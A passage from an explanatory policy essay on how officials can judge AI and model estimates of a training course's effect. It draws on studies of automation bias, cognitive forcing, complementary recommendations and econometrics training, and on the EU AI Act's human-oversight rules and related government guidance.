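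At best, then, a trial of the training course that needed 600 people would need 480. The reduction might be smaller, because one of the test experiments measured opposition to "cancel culture", which a model can probably predict from a person's politics more easily than it can predict who will have a job next year. The ministry would still have to wait a year for the result, but the official would get an estimate from real jobseekers, with a standard error she could trust more than a chatbot's stated range.

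### Judging before seeing the advice

Even when estimates improve, readers can still accept them without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think first, called cognitive forcing functions. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

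The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. The comparison groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these groups also saw a warning when the AI's confidence was low. The task did not involve estimates of a policy's effect.

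| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but on cases the AI got wrong, their users still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

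Forcing people to think did not make them more accurate overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. People seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad, much as in the student-grading experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. The forcing designs would have done better if the AI had been wrong more often.

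The designs also made the system seem more complex. Average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who liked or trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. A ministry that chose tools by user satisfaction might therefore reject the ones that best help its officials avoid the system's mistakes. On the full task, the improvement when the system was wrong was significant only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

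The experiment found no significant differences between the three designs, so it doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. But judging first does make it possible to measure an effect estimate's influence. If the official writes down "2 points, give or take 2" before opening the briefing, she and her colleagues can calculate how much weight she then gives the model's estimate. This takes a few minutes, which is trivial for a national programme but not for a caseworker with forty clients. She may also be more reluctant to move from 2 after committing herself to it, even when the model's estimate is good.

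### Whether explanations increase over-reliance

Buçinca and colleagues designed the forcing functions because explanations had not solved the problem. They cite studies in which explanations failed to help people spot wrong advice, and some in which explanations increased reliance on it. They argue that checking every explanation takes effort, so people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

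Their own experiment can't test this, because it had no comparison group who saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The policing experiments made that kind of comparison, and explanations mostly left trust unchanged. It is therefore safer to say that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance than that they usually increase it.

A language model's explanation of its reasoning may also leave out inputs that affected its answer, as happened in research cited by Hullman and colleagues. A chatbot that justifies its estimate of 8 points by describing a successful course in Denmark may not have used that course to produce the estimate. The official can check whether the Danish course worked, but she still won't know whether the forecast is sound.

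### Recommendations designed around the reader

A model can also help more if its designers consider what the reader already knows. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 online participants who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, but only 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants were. Perfect use of either piece of information alone would have made 76 per cent of decisions correct.

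One algorithm made the best recommendation for each personality type as a whole. It recommended hiring type E because at least half of those applicants were good. A second algorithm ignored engineers because participants would probably hire them without help. Most of the remaining type E applicants were bad, so it recommended against hiring them. Two other versions gave no recommendation when the participant's own information was likely to be better.

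| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best for the algorithm alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Designed to complement the participant | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Best for the algorithm alone, with some left out | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, with some left out | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The complementary algorithm would have done worse than the first if nobody had ever overridden it. It worked because people mostly ignored it for engineers and followed it elsewhere. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, in general, an algorithm's usefulness depends on the average benefit among the cases where its recommendation changes the decision, not the average over all cases.

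A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last version, making only one mistake in 25, but participants did at least as well with the simpler complementary one. Nearly four in ten of those who got recommendations failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who passed.

A ministry could apply this by having the model estimate what the official knows least about. She may know which employers in a town are hiring, while the model can draw on records of how thousands of earlier trainees fared. But the approach becomes dangerous if analysts adjust the model's estimates to suit the reader. An analyst who doubled every estimate for a minister who discounts by half would give her accurate beliefs until she noticed, and after that she would have no reason to trust any of his figures. A new minister who discounted differently would be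 misled from the start.

### Training officials in econometrics

A government can teach policymakers to judge an estimate instead of adapting the estimate to them. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, ran a randomised trial with Pakistani officials at the academy that prepares them for their posts. The officials were entering the service that year, after a competitive exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass. The paper nevertheless calls them deputy ministers, and a World Bank blog post on the trial, *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, calls them senior civil servants.

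A lottery assigned each official either a self-help book or *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to methods for estimating effects. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and took part in a discussion. The researchers later asked the officials what they would pay for different kinds of evidence. Compared with the self-help group, those trained in econometrics would spend 300 per cent more public money on randomised trials and 50 per cent less on correlational studies, which show only that two things go together. The training did not change what they would pay for a senior official's advice.

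The officials also chose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, before and after reading about a trial that found long-run benefits from the treatment. Among the trained officials, the share choosing treatment rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The increase came only from those who had expected a smaller benefit than the trial found. The untrained group did not respond to the trial, and some of its members moved their beliefs away from the result.

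These findings suggest that training, unlike most display formats, can make people value strong evidence more and weak evidence less. Local officials in the People Lab's survey gave a large effect the same credit whatever method had produced it. The researchers also tried to rule out that officials were merely pleasing them, by suggesting that the officials choose the computer labs.

A government should want an independent replication before it copies the programme, because the reported effect is very large for one book and a workshop. Scores in regular exams on research methods and public policy, held four to six months later, rose by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The paper also says in one place that almost nobody dropped out and in another that about 10 per cent did.

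The test also measured how strongly officials responded to one trial, not whether they responded by the right amount. Someone who has learned that randomised trials are the ideal might trust a small trial too much, or dismiss a sound estimate from records. Researchers could test whether training helps officials judge model estimates by giving trained officials two causal-forest estimates of 8 points, one based on a lottery and the other on records of volunteers.

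### Setting the bar before the estimate arrives

An official who likes a course can always find a reason to trust a high estimate or doubt a low one. The ministry can make this harder by fixing a funding rule before anybody has seen the result. The rule should depend on precision. If the prior is 2 points with a standard deviation of 2 and the break-even point is 4, the estimate has to exceed 2 + (4 − 2)/k:

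| Typical error of the estimate | Weight k | Estimate needed for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 1 | 0.80 | 4.5 points |
| Standard error of 1, plus a typical unrecorded error of 3 | 0.29 | 9 points |
| Standard error of 4 | 0.20 | 12 points |

Under this rule, an estimate of 8 is enough only in the first row. The rule would also stop a good result from getting more weight than an equally surprising bad one.

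However, an analyst who knows that the course needs 9 points could try several models until one gives 9.1, so he should also register his method in advance. The rule covers only employment, so if the minister also wants to keep a local college open, she can either put a value on that beforehand or override the rule and publish her reasons. Overrides would then be visible, but a large number might mean that the rule was badly designed rather than that ministers were biased.

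### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

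Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest step, since teaching students about it in the cockpit experiments reduced only one of the two kinds of error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act places too much of the duty on providers, even though the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people and AI work together.

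The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

A tool that estimates the national effect of a training course for a minister's briefing would probably not count as high-risk. Annex III mostly lists uses that affect particular people, such as deciding who may receive public benefits or assigning people to vocational training. The rules would therefore probably apply if an employment office used the same causal forest's estimates, such as the 12 points for the long-term unemployed, to decide which jobseekers get a place.

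This leaves out decisions that may affect far more people than any single caseworker's decisions do. One defence of the omission is that a minister has to answer to parliament for her choices, while a rejected jobseeker needs legal protection against a system she can't see. That defence is weaker if parliament never learns that the estimate came from a model.

### Green's objection to human oversight

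Rules like Article 14 rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight asked of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision.

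His objection applies strongly to estimates of policy effects, because officials seldom find out when an estimate was wrong. A minister already makes the funding decision, so a rule requiring a human decision would only make the process sound more reassuring.

Human oversight sometimes works, as it did at the child-abuse hotline and in the Dane County court. But the people there had their own evidence about each case, which the ministry official may lack.

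In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but argues for institutions designed to allow for this, for instance by requiring reasons and having several people decide together. In the cockpit experiments, adding a second person made no difference, so a ministry would need to give the second reviewer separate evidence or a separate task.

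Green wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works in practice, and then to obtain public approval before adopting the tool. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. For the training course, the ministry could put some estimates it knows are wrong into practice briefings and publish how many its reviewers catch.

### Government guidance

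Existing guidance covers some of this in general terms. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015), which covers all government analysis, calls for independent checks in proportion to the risk and says analysts should explain uncertainty to those who commission the work.

A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, people's rights or access to public services. A model might meet that definition if its estimate determined which courses received money, but might not if the estimate was one of many in a briefing.

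The closest official precedent for shrinkage is the British Treasury's guidance on optimism bias, which tells officials to raise early estimates of a project's cost by a percentage based on past overruns, up to 44 per cent for standard civil engineering works. A table of what past training courses achieved would similarly give analysts an agreed average to shrink the model's estimate towards. They would first have to check that the estimate had not already been corrected in this way.
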